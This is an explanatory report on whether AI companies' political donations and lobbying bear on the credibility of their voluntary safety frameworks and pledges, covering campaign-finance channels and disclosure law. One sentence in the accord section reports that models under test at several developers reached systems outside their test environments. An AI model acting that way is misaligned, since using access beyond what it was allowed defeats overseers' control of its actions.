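# Does AI developers' political spending undermine the credibility of their safety commitments?

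## Which safety promises and which political spending are in question?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse, and in some cases to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Over the same period, and especially before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the companies, their executives and their investors became large political donors. Their money went both to groups that want few binding rules on AI and to groups that want more.

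A company's safety promise is credible to the extent that outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it when doing so requires a sacrifice. Outsiders deciding how far to trust such promises may reasonably ask whether the donations are evidence for or against their credibility.

### The promises

Most of the detail in developers' safety promises is in voluntary safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it could meaningfully help a group with modest resources develop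 a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Other levels cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research.

Google then tests its models periodically, with an alert level low enough to leave time to act before a model crosses the threshold. When a model reaches the alert level, the company draws up a response that includes protection against misuse by customers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Before a public release, the company writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and its own governance bodies decide whether the argument is good enough.

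That leaves Google a lot of discretion. It chose the thresholds, judges the results and can revise the document. Google also wrote in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Other companies' frameworks differ in their categories and strictness, but most have the same basic parts: a threshold, a test, safeguards and a decision made by the company itself.

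Alongside the frameworks stand joint pledges, which several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation. There have been three main ones.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to have internal and external testers check their models for dangerous flaws before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September.

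Sixteen companies went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Several of today's frameworks date from this pledge.

The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that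 train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it does what its designers intend), including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
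4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all these reports and oversees the repairs.

The executives also agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They had a recent reason to include this pledge, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside their test environments.

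Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei told journalists the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

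The signatories probably gave up little. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already put several of the recommended practices in place, so those parts of the accord only commit them to carry on as before. The accord also looks weaker than the Seoul pledge in one respect. Its four layers settle who checks whom, but none of them, in Mascellino's summary, sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

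### The channels of political money

Companies and people connected to them can put money into American politics in several ways, which differ in who is accountable for a contribution and who can see it.

- Direct lobbying: a company pays its own staff or hired firms to argue its case to legislators and officials.
- Trade associations: companies pay dues to an industry body, which lobbies on behalf of all its members. A position can then reach Congress without any one company's name on it.
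- Company PACs: a company may run a political action committee to which its managers, staff and shareholders give limited sums, and which gives limited sums to candidates. The company's own funds may not go into those gifts.
- Super PACs: these political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. They must name their donors, and they may not coordinate their spending with candidates.
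- 501(c)(4) groups: these are tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofits, which take their name from a section of the tax code. They may lobby without limit and do some election work, and they usually need not name their donors publicly. Election spending whose original source stays hidden from the public is dark money.
- Personal gifts: executives, investors and staff can give their own money to candidates, super PACs or nonprofits. In law the gift is theirs and not their employer's.

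One political operation often combines several of these. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, heads a network. It passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and to American Mission, which works in Republican ones, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements. The network favours light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

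Its main opponent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favours stronger AI safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) lists the three super PACs tied to the group: Public First PAC, the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy PAC, and the Republican-leaning Defending Our Values PAC.

### Who gave what

The table lists the main disclosed gifts to these two networks in the 2025-26 election cycle, and one large gift to a committee that does not specialise in AI. Most of the figures come from Rozen (2026), *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen and Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

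| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Company or person | Recipient's stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI) and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Persons | A single national AI framework, without rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" | Rozen |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million ($25 million each) | Persons | As above | Stan |
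| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million | Company | Stronger AI safeguards, and no federal preemption of state AI laws | Rozen |
| Dario Amodei (chief executive of Anthropic) | Public First PAC | $1 million | Person | Tighter AI regulation | Axios |
| Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Public First PAC | More than $2 million by mid-2026, possibly including Amodei's gift | Persons | Tighter AI regulation | Axios |
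| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million, in 2025 | Persons | Support for President Trump | The Straits Times |

Only one of these donors is a company. OpenAI has described the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future as personal, and the filings support that as a matter of law, although Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also signed the September accord on the company's behalf. The Andreessen and Horowitz money is slightly harder to classify. Rozen attributes the $50 million to the two founders together with their firm, whereas Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* records the whole sum as individual donations. Stan's figure of $25 million from each man is consistent with the tracker, so the table lists them as individuals.

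*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gift is a restricted grant, a donation that the recipient may use only for stated purposes, and that Anthropic stipulated that the money may not go to elections. The gift therefore doesn't belong in a total of "election spending", at least on the face of the terms.

Meta is not in the table, but it funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California and backs another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

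AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks political spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. White's count, in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), draws on filings up to 3 November 2026. White classes $50.2 million of the total as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans.

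The $79 million includes spending by both camps, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent campaigning against regulation. Stan reports that in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future's network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, while Public First's network spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is still more than a quarter of the national total. The party split is misleading for the same reason, because it counts money spent for and against the same Democrat in a primary as Democratic spending.

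The figure also covers only independent expenditures, the money that super PACs spend for or against candidates without coordinating with them. It excludes lobbying, spending on state races, nonprofits' policy advertisements and direct gifts to candidates, which are small by comparison. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, for instance, received $231,300 from AI companies and executives, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*.

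### Why published totals differ

Newspapers and campaign groups have put the AI industry's political money at between about $40 million and well over $200 million for the same election cycle. Most of these figures are accurate, but they measure different things, as Leading the Future's own accounts show.

The largest figures tend to be announced totals. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) noted that Leading the Future had announced more than $125 million by late February 2026, while its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million raised. Some of that gap is timing, because more money arrived in 2026. But announced totals can also include pledges that donors later withdraw. According to Rozen, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Brockmans had backed out of giving the group a second $25 million, so a total that counted that pledge would have been $25 million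 too high.

Transfers cause a different problem, because money sent to an affiliated committee counts as paid out even if it hasn't yet been spent on politics. Leading the Future reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that by the end of 2025 it had received $50.3 million, paid out $11.0 million and kept $39.3 million. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the network as a whole entered 2026 with $49.6 million in cash. So roughly $10 million of the $11 million must have moved to affiliated committees, which still held it.

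The same thing happened on a larger scale in the second quarter of 2026, when Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. On the other side, Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Public First PAC transferred $3.3 million of the $3.4 million it had raised. Adding up every committee's receipts counts all this money twice.

Spending totals lag behind fundraising totals until the campaign is over. By the end of June, the two largest AI groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates and said they had raised more than $200 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

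Counts also differ in which groups they include. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) followed 17 committees and counted $54 million in spending by 12 June, more than the two groups CNBC tracked had spent by the end of that month. White's AI category includes small groups outside the two main networks, such as Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by tech workers that campaigns for stricter rules.

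Contributions can also be attributed to the wrong donor, which may be the most serious problem when judging companies. White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* includes a chart that lists $37.6 million in contributions for OpenAI and $20 million for Anthropic. The OpenAI figure appears to include its executives' personal gifts. A quick reader could conclude that OpenAI as a company had outspent Anthropic, when the largest known gifts on OpenAI's side came from its president's household.

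Spending is the figure to use for measuring the effect on elections, but a donor's intentions are better judged by what the donor gave, to whom and on what terms. A super PAC's later choice of races reflects its managers at least as much as its funders.

### Influence on democracy and evidence about promises

Much of the criticism of this money concerns democracy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and a few key individuals to super PACs and dark money groups, and argues that sums this large drown out ordinary voters on a matter that affects all of them. It calls for stricter disclosure, real independence between outside groups and candidates, and eventually a reversal of the legal doctrine that allows unlimited spending. The argument applies to Anthropic's money as much as to the Brockmans', because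 if it is wrong for a very rich company to buy more political influence than other people have, a good cause does not obviously make it right.

Whether political spending harms democracy is a separate question from whether it is evidence about a developer's safety promises. If a developer spent $100 million to pass a law that would force it to keep its own promises, the Campaign Legal Center's objection would apply in full, yet the spending might still be a reason to believe the promises. If a developer instead spent $200,000, lawfully and with full disclosure, to defeat the same law, it would do democracy little harm, but an outsider could still learn something important about how the company expects to behave when keeping its promises becomes expensive. The sections that follow consider the spending as evidence and leave the democratic question open.

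## Why might political spending change how far a safety promise is believed?

Publishing a safety promise costs a company almost nothing. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, meaning that it affects payoffs only through how listeners respond. Listeners can still have good reason to believe it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when they do and when they don't, using the example of Sally, a job seeker, and Rayco, a company that wants to hire her.

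Suppose an employer, Rayco, has two jobs to fill, one demanding and one easy. Sally, an applicant, knows how able she is, but Rayco does not. If an able Sally would find the easy job dull and a less able Sally would find the demanding one stressful, Rayco can ask her, because she gains nothing by lying. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring performance, Sally will want that job whatever her ability. She will say she is able in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her answer.

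A safety promise is open to the same doubt as Sally's claim to the better-paid job. A developer wants customers, staff and governments to believe it would hold back a dangerous model whether or not it really would, and it can publish the same document either way. The comparison is a little too harsh, since Farrell and Rabin also observe that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. Even so, an outsider has to look beyond the document to tell whether the developer means it.

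### Costly signals

The usual remedy is a costly signal, an action that reveals intentions because it would be too expensive for someone who did not hold them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds in a 2023 brief on AI:

- Tying hands: the company pays only if it breaks its word, for example by losing face after dropping a public commitment to test its models.
- Sunk costs: the company pays at the outset, for example by building testing facilities.
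- Installment costs: the company takes on payments that fall due later, for example for continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: the company pays at the outset but can recover the money over time, depending on what it does next. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

On this list, a voluntary safety framework is a bit more than cheap talk, because a company that publicly abandons one may damage its reputation. How much more depends on how severe that damage would be. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how a state could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against its rivals, and identifies two ways such promises can fail. The gains from breaking the promise can grow until they far exceed a penalty that once looked large. The promiser can also change, either because new people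 take charge or because the same people come to want different things.

Companies face both problems too. A developer may write its framework when delaying a release would cost a few months of modest revenue, then have to apply it when a delay would cost billions and new investors are waiting.

### A promise its author can rewrite

A company can escape the penalty more simply by changing the promise before breaking it. Google's power to revise its own framework is typical. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, finds that frontier developers revise their commitments unilaterally and that no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a model. The joint pledges are not much firmer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that voluntary measures carry no penalties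 for noncompliance and often include no way to monitor it.

The wording of the frameworks adds to the difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from backsliding unless a company publishes a log explaining its changes.

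Developers can revise their safety frameworks quickly. Anthropic lists four versions of its framework that took effect between February and May 2026. The first introduced safety goals that Anthropic (2026) described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

*California SB 53* (2025) puts some limits on this freedom. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statement about its compliance. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. But the developer can still withdraw a promise fairly easily, because it may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

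Political spending is useful evidence of a company's plans because the company spends mainly to get a result it wants, rather than to describe itself. A company that intends to keep a promise should lose little if a law requires it to do so. If it pays to stop that law, one natural explanation is that it wants to remain free to drop the promise later.

### How a pledge and lobbying can form one strategy

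Economists who study self-regulation have a theory in which the pledge and the lobbying are compatible, whereas that explanation treats them as contradictory. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that citizens who want a law must spend time and money campaigning for it. They will campaign only if the law would improve on the status quo by enough to justify the time and money. Firms can therefore first volunteer enough improvement that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

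Firms that spend more on politics can volunteer fewer safety measures and still deter campaigns for a law. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and winning it would cost campaigners $30 million. If firms volunteer measures worth $71 million, the law would add only $29 million, so sensible campaigners would not pursue it. If the firms also fund the law's opponents and raise the cost of winning to $60 million, measures worth $41 million are enough to deter the campaigners.

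Under this theory, political spending can make even a sincere pledge less credible. Maxwell and colleagues found that American firms did cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. But firms keep their word because of that threat, so if a company's political spending removes it for good, the spending also removes a reason to keep the promise.

Lyon was fairly relaxed about self-regulation in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation* that set out the theory for general readers. He argued that campaigners who find the voluntary measures inadequate can still press for a law with the resources they have saved. This defence is reasonable as long as they can go back to the legislature. Federal preemption would weaken it, because campaigners could no longer turn to the states.

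Some experimental evidence suggests that modest pledges head off stricter rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek tougher regulation, most of all when every company in an industry took part. Joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments may therefore do more to forestall legislation than any one company's framework does.

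In another model, a firm lobbies for bad rules but still behaves well. de Bettignies and Robinson argue that some employees value the chance to correct a social problem, and that their employer can capture part of that value. Such a firm may prefer inefficient rules because good ones would leave it less to correct. An outsider would therefore be wrong to treat its lobbying as proof that it would break its pledge.

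### How much should one donation change the estimate?

Firms that keep their safety promises and firms that break them might both oppose a law, so opposition should lower belief in a firm's promise only to the extent that promise-breakers oppose the law more often. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate by how much. The figures below are hypothetical.

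Suppose 200 firms have made the same costly promise, which 100 will keep and 100 will break. An outsider who knows only this should put the chance that any one firm keeps its promise at 50%. Suppose also that 20 of the keepers and 60 of the breakers fund opponents of regulation. Only 20 of those 80 funders will keep their promise, so an outsider who sees a firm fund opponents of regulation should lower the estimate to 25%.

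If 50% of the keepers fund opponents, the funders include 50 keepers and 60 breakers, and the estimate falls only to 50 in 110, or about 45%.

| Keepers who fund opponents | Breakers who fund opponents | Estimate after seeing such funding | Estimate if the firm funds no opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The starting estimate also matters. With rates of 20% and 60%, someone who was 80% confident that the firm would keep its word would still be 57% confident after learning of a donation. People who disagree about a company after learning of a donation may do so only because they started with different estimates.

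Applying the rule again for every donation would also be a mistake, because ten donations that follow from one decision to back a political network are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers. There are only a handful of developers, and few of their most expensive promises have come due. Much of the argument about political spending is over whether the keepers' rate is nearer 20% or 50%, which depends on how many good reasons an honest company could have for opposing a law.

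### Honest reasons to oppose a law

An honest company could have several reasons to oppose a safety law, one being that the law may be badly drafted. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a market in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and others adapt it for particular uses. If the government sets a weak safety standard for the adapters alone, the original builder can cut its spending on safety, knowing that the adapters will have to make up the difference. The final product can then be less safe than it would have been with no law, so a developer that cared only about safety would be right to oppose such a law.

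A company might also want one federal rule instead of fifty state ones. Even if every state required roughly what the company already does, each could set its own definitions, deadlines and reporting forms, and the paperwork may take time that staff would otherwise spend testing models. This explains support for a federal standard with real requirements. It is a less convincing explanation for spending to eliminate state laws without replacing them.

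Flexibility is probably the best of these reasons. Anthropic says in its account of its February 2026 revision that its models came to pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge. The company could then no longer use the tests to argue that the risk was low, although passing them did not prove that the models were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. A law that required the tests of 2023 could have made developers keep running them after they had stopped being informative. Stelling and colleagues criticize discretionary wording but accept that it may be pragmatic while the science is so unsettled.

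Political gifts are also imprecise, because a donor to a super PAC supports its whole programme but may care mostly about competition with China or the supply of electricity to data centres.

For these reasons, opposition to "regulation" in general should not change an outsider's estimate much. The reasons apply less to some laws, though. The flexibility objection, for example, is weak against a law like SB 53, which lets each developer write and amend its own framework.

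### Why a company that keeps its promises might want a law

Safety costs money, and a company that spends it can fall behind a rival that doesn't. Developers make this argument themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for the change to its safety policy.

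If that is the obstacle, a law that binds every developer would remove it. Laufer and colleagues find that a law setting suitable standards for both the builder and the adapters can work as a commitment device and leave all of them better off. So a company that says it would do more for safety if its rivals had to do the same, and then pays to defeat a law that would make them do so, needs to explain why it opposed the law.

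Another example with invented figures combines this argument with the honest objections. Suppose a law requires what two firms have already promised, and compliance paperwork and legal risk would cost each of them $10 million. The firm that intends to keep its promise gains $30 million because rivals can no longer undercut it, so the law leaves it $20 million better off. The firm that intends to break its promise doesn't get that gain, and it loses the $50 million it would have saved by breaking the promise. Including the $10 million in compliance and legal costs, it would pay up to $60 million to stop the law, so in this example only that firm has a reason to fund the law's opponents.

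If clumsy drafting raised the cost of compliance to $100 million, the keeper would be $70 million worse off under the law and the breaker $150 million worse off, so both would have a reason to fight it. Opposition to a cheap, well-fitted law is therefore much stronger evidence that a developer is a breaker than opposition to a clumsy one.

Support for a law needs the same scrutiny. As Lyon recounts in Regulation, the chemical company DuPont volunteered in 1988 to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and its decision helped bring about stricter international rules. DuPont also had a substantial lead in producing the substitutes. A company that profits from a rule has good reason to follow it, so this kind of commercial motive doesn't make its promise less believable. But the company's support for the rule is poor evidence of how it would behave if safety conflicted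 with profit.

### If every frontier company has to maximise profit

Some critics think it is misguided to infer developers' intentions from their donations. Building frontier models takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and very rich investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. A developer that repeatedly gave up profit for safety would lose its funding, and then its researchers, to one that did not. On this view, only developers that maximise profit remain at the frontier, whatever their founders intended. These developers will resist binding rules or shape them to their advantage, and will drop any pledge that becomes too expensive.

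If the critics are right, an outsider learns almost nothing new from a donation. Every company faces the same pressure, so those with sincere leaders fund opponents of regulation as often as the others do. In the last row of the table, the estimate therefore stays where it began, at 50%. The critics themselves would start much lower than that, because of how the companies raise their money, and the donations would not change their estimate.

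The argument is strong for promises that are very expensive to keep. It is weaker for those that cost little, since customers want reliable products and a company seeking only profit will often test its models anyway. It also does not easily explain why Anthropic has funded a group that wants stronger safeguards while OpenAI's president has funded one that wants lighter rules. Companies may well profit from regulation too, as DuPont did, but then the need for profit does not determine which side a company takes, and its choice is informative again.

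### Three tests

Research on corporate sustainability faced a similar problem before research on AI did. In *CSR needs CPR*, Lyon, Delmas and colleagues complained that most measures of a company's environmental record ignore its lobbying, which can affect the environment more than its own operations. Counting all political activity against a company would be as crude as ignoring it. Three questions help identify which spending should count.

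1. **Does the spending oppose the very thing the company promised?** Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2023) presents a voluntary code under which firms should actively strive to align their political activities with their commitments. A company that has promised outside testing and pays to defeat a law requiring outside testing fails this test. If it pays to defeat a tax on data centres, the spending has no bearing on the promise.

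2. **Can the spending fairly be attributed to the company?** The code also covers trade associations and other third parties that exert influence on a company's behalf, according to The Good Lobby's *TGL Scorecard Erb Principles* (2024), so a separate legal identity does not settle the matter. What counts is how far the people who chose to spend the money are the people who will decide whether to keep the promise. Money from the company's own treasury is the clearest case. A chief executive's personal gift is weaker evidence about the company, though still relevant, and an outside investor's gift is weaker again.

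3. **Did the donor conceal it?** A company with a respectable objection to a law can usually state it in public. If it hides its funding, it may expect people to see a conflict with its promises. Donors do have other reasons for privacy, such as fear of retaliation by politicians, so concealment should add to suspicion without proving anything.

An outsider also learns less from a clean record when political spending can be hidden. The last column of the table assumes that the outsider would know if the firm had funded opponents of regulation. If the firm could have given through a nonprofit that does not name its donors, finding no such funding should raise the estimate by much less.

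## What must companies disclose about political money under US law?

No single American law makes a company publish a list of its political spending. Congress wrote separate rules for each channel, and most of them require whoever receives the money to report it, rather than the company that gave it. Securities law doesn't require such a list either, because Congress has repeatedly used budget laws to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from making listed companies tell shareholders about their political gifts. To work out what a developer spent, an outsider has to combine the filings of committees, nonprofits and lobbyists, and some of the information never becomes public.

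### Super PACs, company PACs and personal gifts

Super PACs have to disclose the most. They give the FEC the name, address, occupation and employer of everyone who contributes more than $200 in a year, along with a list of the people and firms they pay. The employer entry helps trace an industry's money.

These filings show that some corporate gifts are much smaller than those from founders and executives. In a May 2026 complaint to the FEC about Leading the Future's network, Campaign Legal Center (2026) lists $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity, and $250,000 to American Mission from a company that a co-founder of the software firm Palantir appears to control. The complaint also lists $50 million from the firm Andreessen Horowitz, separate from its founders' gifts, which Stan's report and Transformer's tracker do not include. Readers who rely on summaries of the filings can therefore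 be left unsure who gave what, even when the donors are named.

Another weakness is that donor disclosure can come after the vote. A super PAC must report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but it names its donors only in monthly or quarterly reports. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes how Lead Left PAC, a new committee with no connection to AI, spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries and arranged its reporting so that voters would learn who funded it only afterwards. Campaign Legal Center concedes that this is currently lawful.

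A donor's name also reveals less when the donor is a nonprofit. If Public First Action gives money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the PAC names only Public First Action, not the nonprofit's own donors. The money may then move to another PAC. In the first quarter of 2026, Public First PAC passed on just over $1 million, $740,000 of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC and the rest to Defending Our Values PAC, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that funding a PAC through a 501(c)(4) is not unusual in Washington.

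The practice becomes illegal when the nonprofit merely lends its name to someone else's contribution. The ethics watchdog CREW alleged such a scheme in a Senate race in November 2026. According to CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*, an obscure new nonprofit appeared to be hiding the true source of millions of dollars given to a super PAC.

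The same prohibition bars a company from reimbursing employees for their personal contributions, whether through bonuses or any other payment, as FEC guidance explains. An executive's gift to a super PAC should therefore be the executive's own money, and the public can see the gift in the super PAC's filing. But the filing doesn't show whether the executive discussed the gift with colleagues or made it with the company's interests in mind.

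Company PACs are the most transparent channel for political money, since they report every candidate they support and every contributor who gives more than $200. They are probably also the least informative, because they can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election and many give to both parties.

### How much election work may a 501(c)(4) do?

Section 501(c)(4) of the tax code exempts nonprofits "operated exclusively for the promotion of social welfare". Under a 1959 Treasury regulation, a group meets this requirement if it is "primarily engaged" in promoting the general welfare. Campaigning for or against candidates doesn't count as social welfare, but a group may do it as long as it isn't its main activity. This primary-purpose test allows election work that a literal reading of "exclusively" would rule out. Lobbying that furthers the group's social welfare purpose counts as social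 welfare, so a group may do an unlimited amount of it.

Lawyers commonly read "primarily" as more than half. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* gives the usual limit, which is that political activity must stay below 50% of the group's spending. A gift to a super PAC counts towards that limit.

Neither the statute nor the regulation contains a percentage, so the 50% figure is not a firm legal limit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, considers all the facts and circumstances, which can include how staff and volunteers spend their time. In 2013 it offered some applicants quick approval if they kept election work to 40% of both their spending and their time. It also proposed clearer definitions that year but withdrew them after more than 150,000 comments, and Congress has since used budget laws to block a replacement. In 2024 a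 federal appeals court applied a stricter test to Memorial Hermann, a Texas health organisation, asking whether it had any substantial purpose other than social welfare. A group that spends 45% of its budget on elections is following common practice, but it has no guarantee that the practice is legal.

Under the test, a grant that forbids election spending can still increase how much the recipient may spend on elections. Suppose a group has $15 million it may spend on anything. Under the 50% reading, it can spend just under $7.5 million on elections. If a donor then gives it $20 million solely for public education, its budget rises to $35 million and its election ceiling to just under $17.5 million, so it can now spend the entire original $15 million on elections.

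A 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections may also owe tax under section 527(f), which applies the 21% corporate rate to the group's election spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller. A group that spent $10 million on elections and earned $500,000 in interest would owe about $105,000, and a group with no investment income would owe nothing. The tax is therefore small for an organisation that spends donations soon after they arrive.

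The public never had a right to see donors' names in a 501(c)(4)'s tax return, but the IRS used to receive the name of anyone who gave $5,000 or more in a year. The Treasury dropped this requirement in 2018. A court struck down the change the next year because the Treasury had not first invited public comment, and the Treasury then issued a formal rule with the same effect in May 2020. The groups must still report the size of each large gift and keep the donors' names on record in case the IRS asks for them.

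The public part of the return shows a group's total revenue and spending, its grants to other organisations, and its own estimate of its election spending. With extensions, a group can file more than ten months after its financial year ends, so the return for an election year may not appear until the following November.

### When a nonprofit has to name its donors

Election law can require disclosures that tax law doesn't. A nonprofit must report to the FEC if it spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures, which must expressly call for a federal candidate's election or defeat. For years, an FEC regulation required the nonprofit to name only donors who gave to further the specific expenditure it was reporting. Hardly any donors give money for a particular ad, so most groups named no one.

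CREW challenged the regulation after Crossroads GPS, a conservative nonprofit, spent millions of dollars on the 2012 Ohio Senate race. The group reported no donors, even though a donor at one of its fundraisers had offered $3 million in matching money for the race. A federal judge struck the regulation down in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2020, in *CREW v. FEC*. The courts held that the statute, 52 U.S.C. 30104(c), requires a group to name everyone who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections, even if the donor had no particular advertisement in mind.

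The decision still leaves much undisclosed. A nonprofit need not name a donor who gives for its general work, or to educate the public about AI, because that donor has not given to influence an election. The rule also applies only to groups that buy the advertisements themselves. If a nonprofit gives the money to a super PAC, the super PAC makes the expenditure and names the nonprofit as the donor.

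It is also hard to prove what a donor intended. In a complaint under the same statute, Campaign Legal Center (2021) accused the nonprofit Big Tent Project of concealing donors who had given for political purposes. To win such a case, a watchdog usually needs an email, a fundraising pitch or a fundraiser guest's account of what was said, as CREW had in effect with Crossroads.

Two other rules can require a nonprofit to disclose. If its major purpose is federal elections, it must register as a political committee and name its donors, as a super PAC does. It must also report broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, if it spends more than $10,000 on them in a year. For these advertisements, it has to name only donors who gave $1,000 or more to further that advertising.

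### An advertisement that praises a candidate

A nonprofit can praise a politician in its advertising and still avoid most of these rules. Public First Action, for example, said in an ad campaign that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call Gottheimer, a Democrat, and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

The advertisement would probably not count as an independent expenditure, because it contains no request for a vote, such as "vote for" or "re-elect", and a viewer could reasonably take it as pressure on a sitting congressman over a policy. Running it on television shortly before Gottheimer's primary would have triggered the broadcast rule, but running it online would not.

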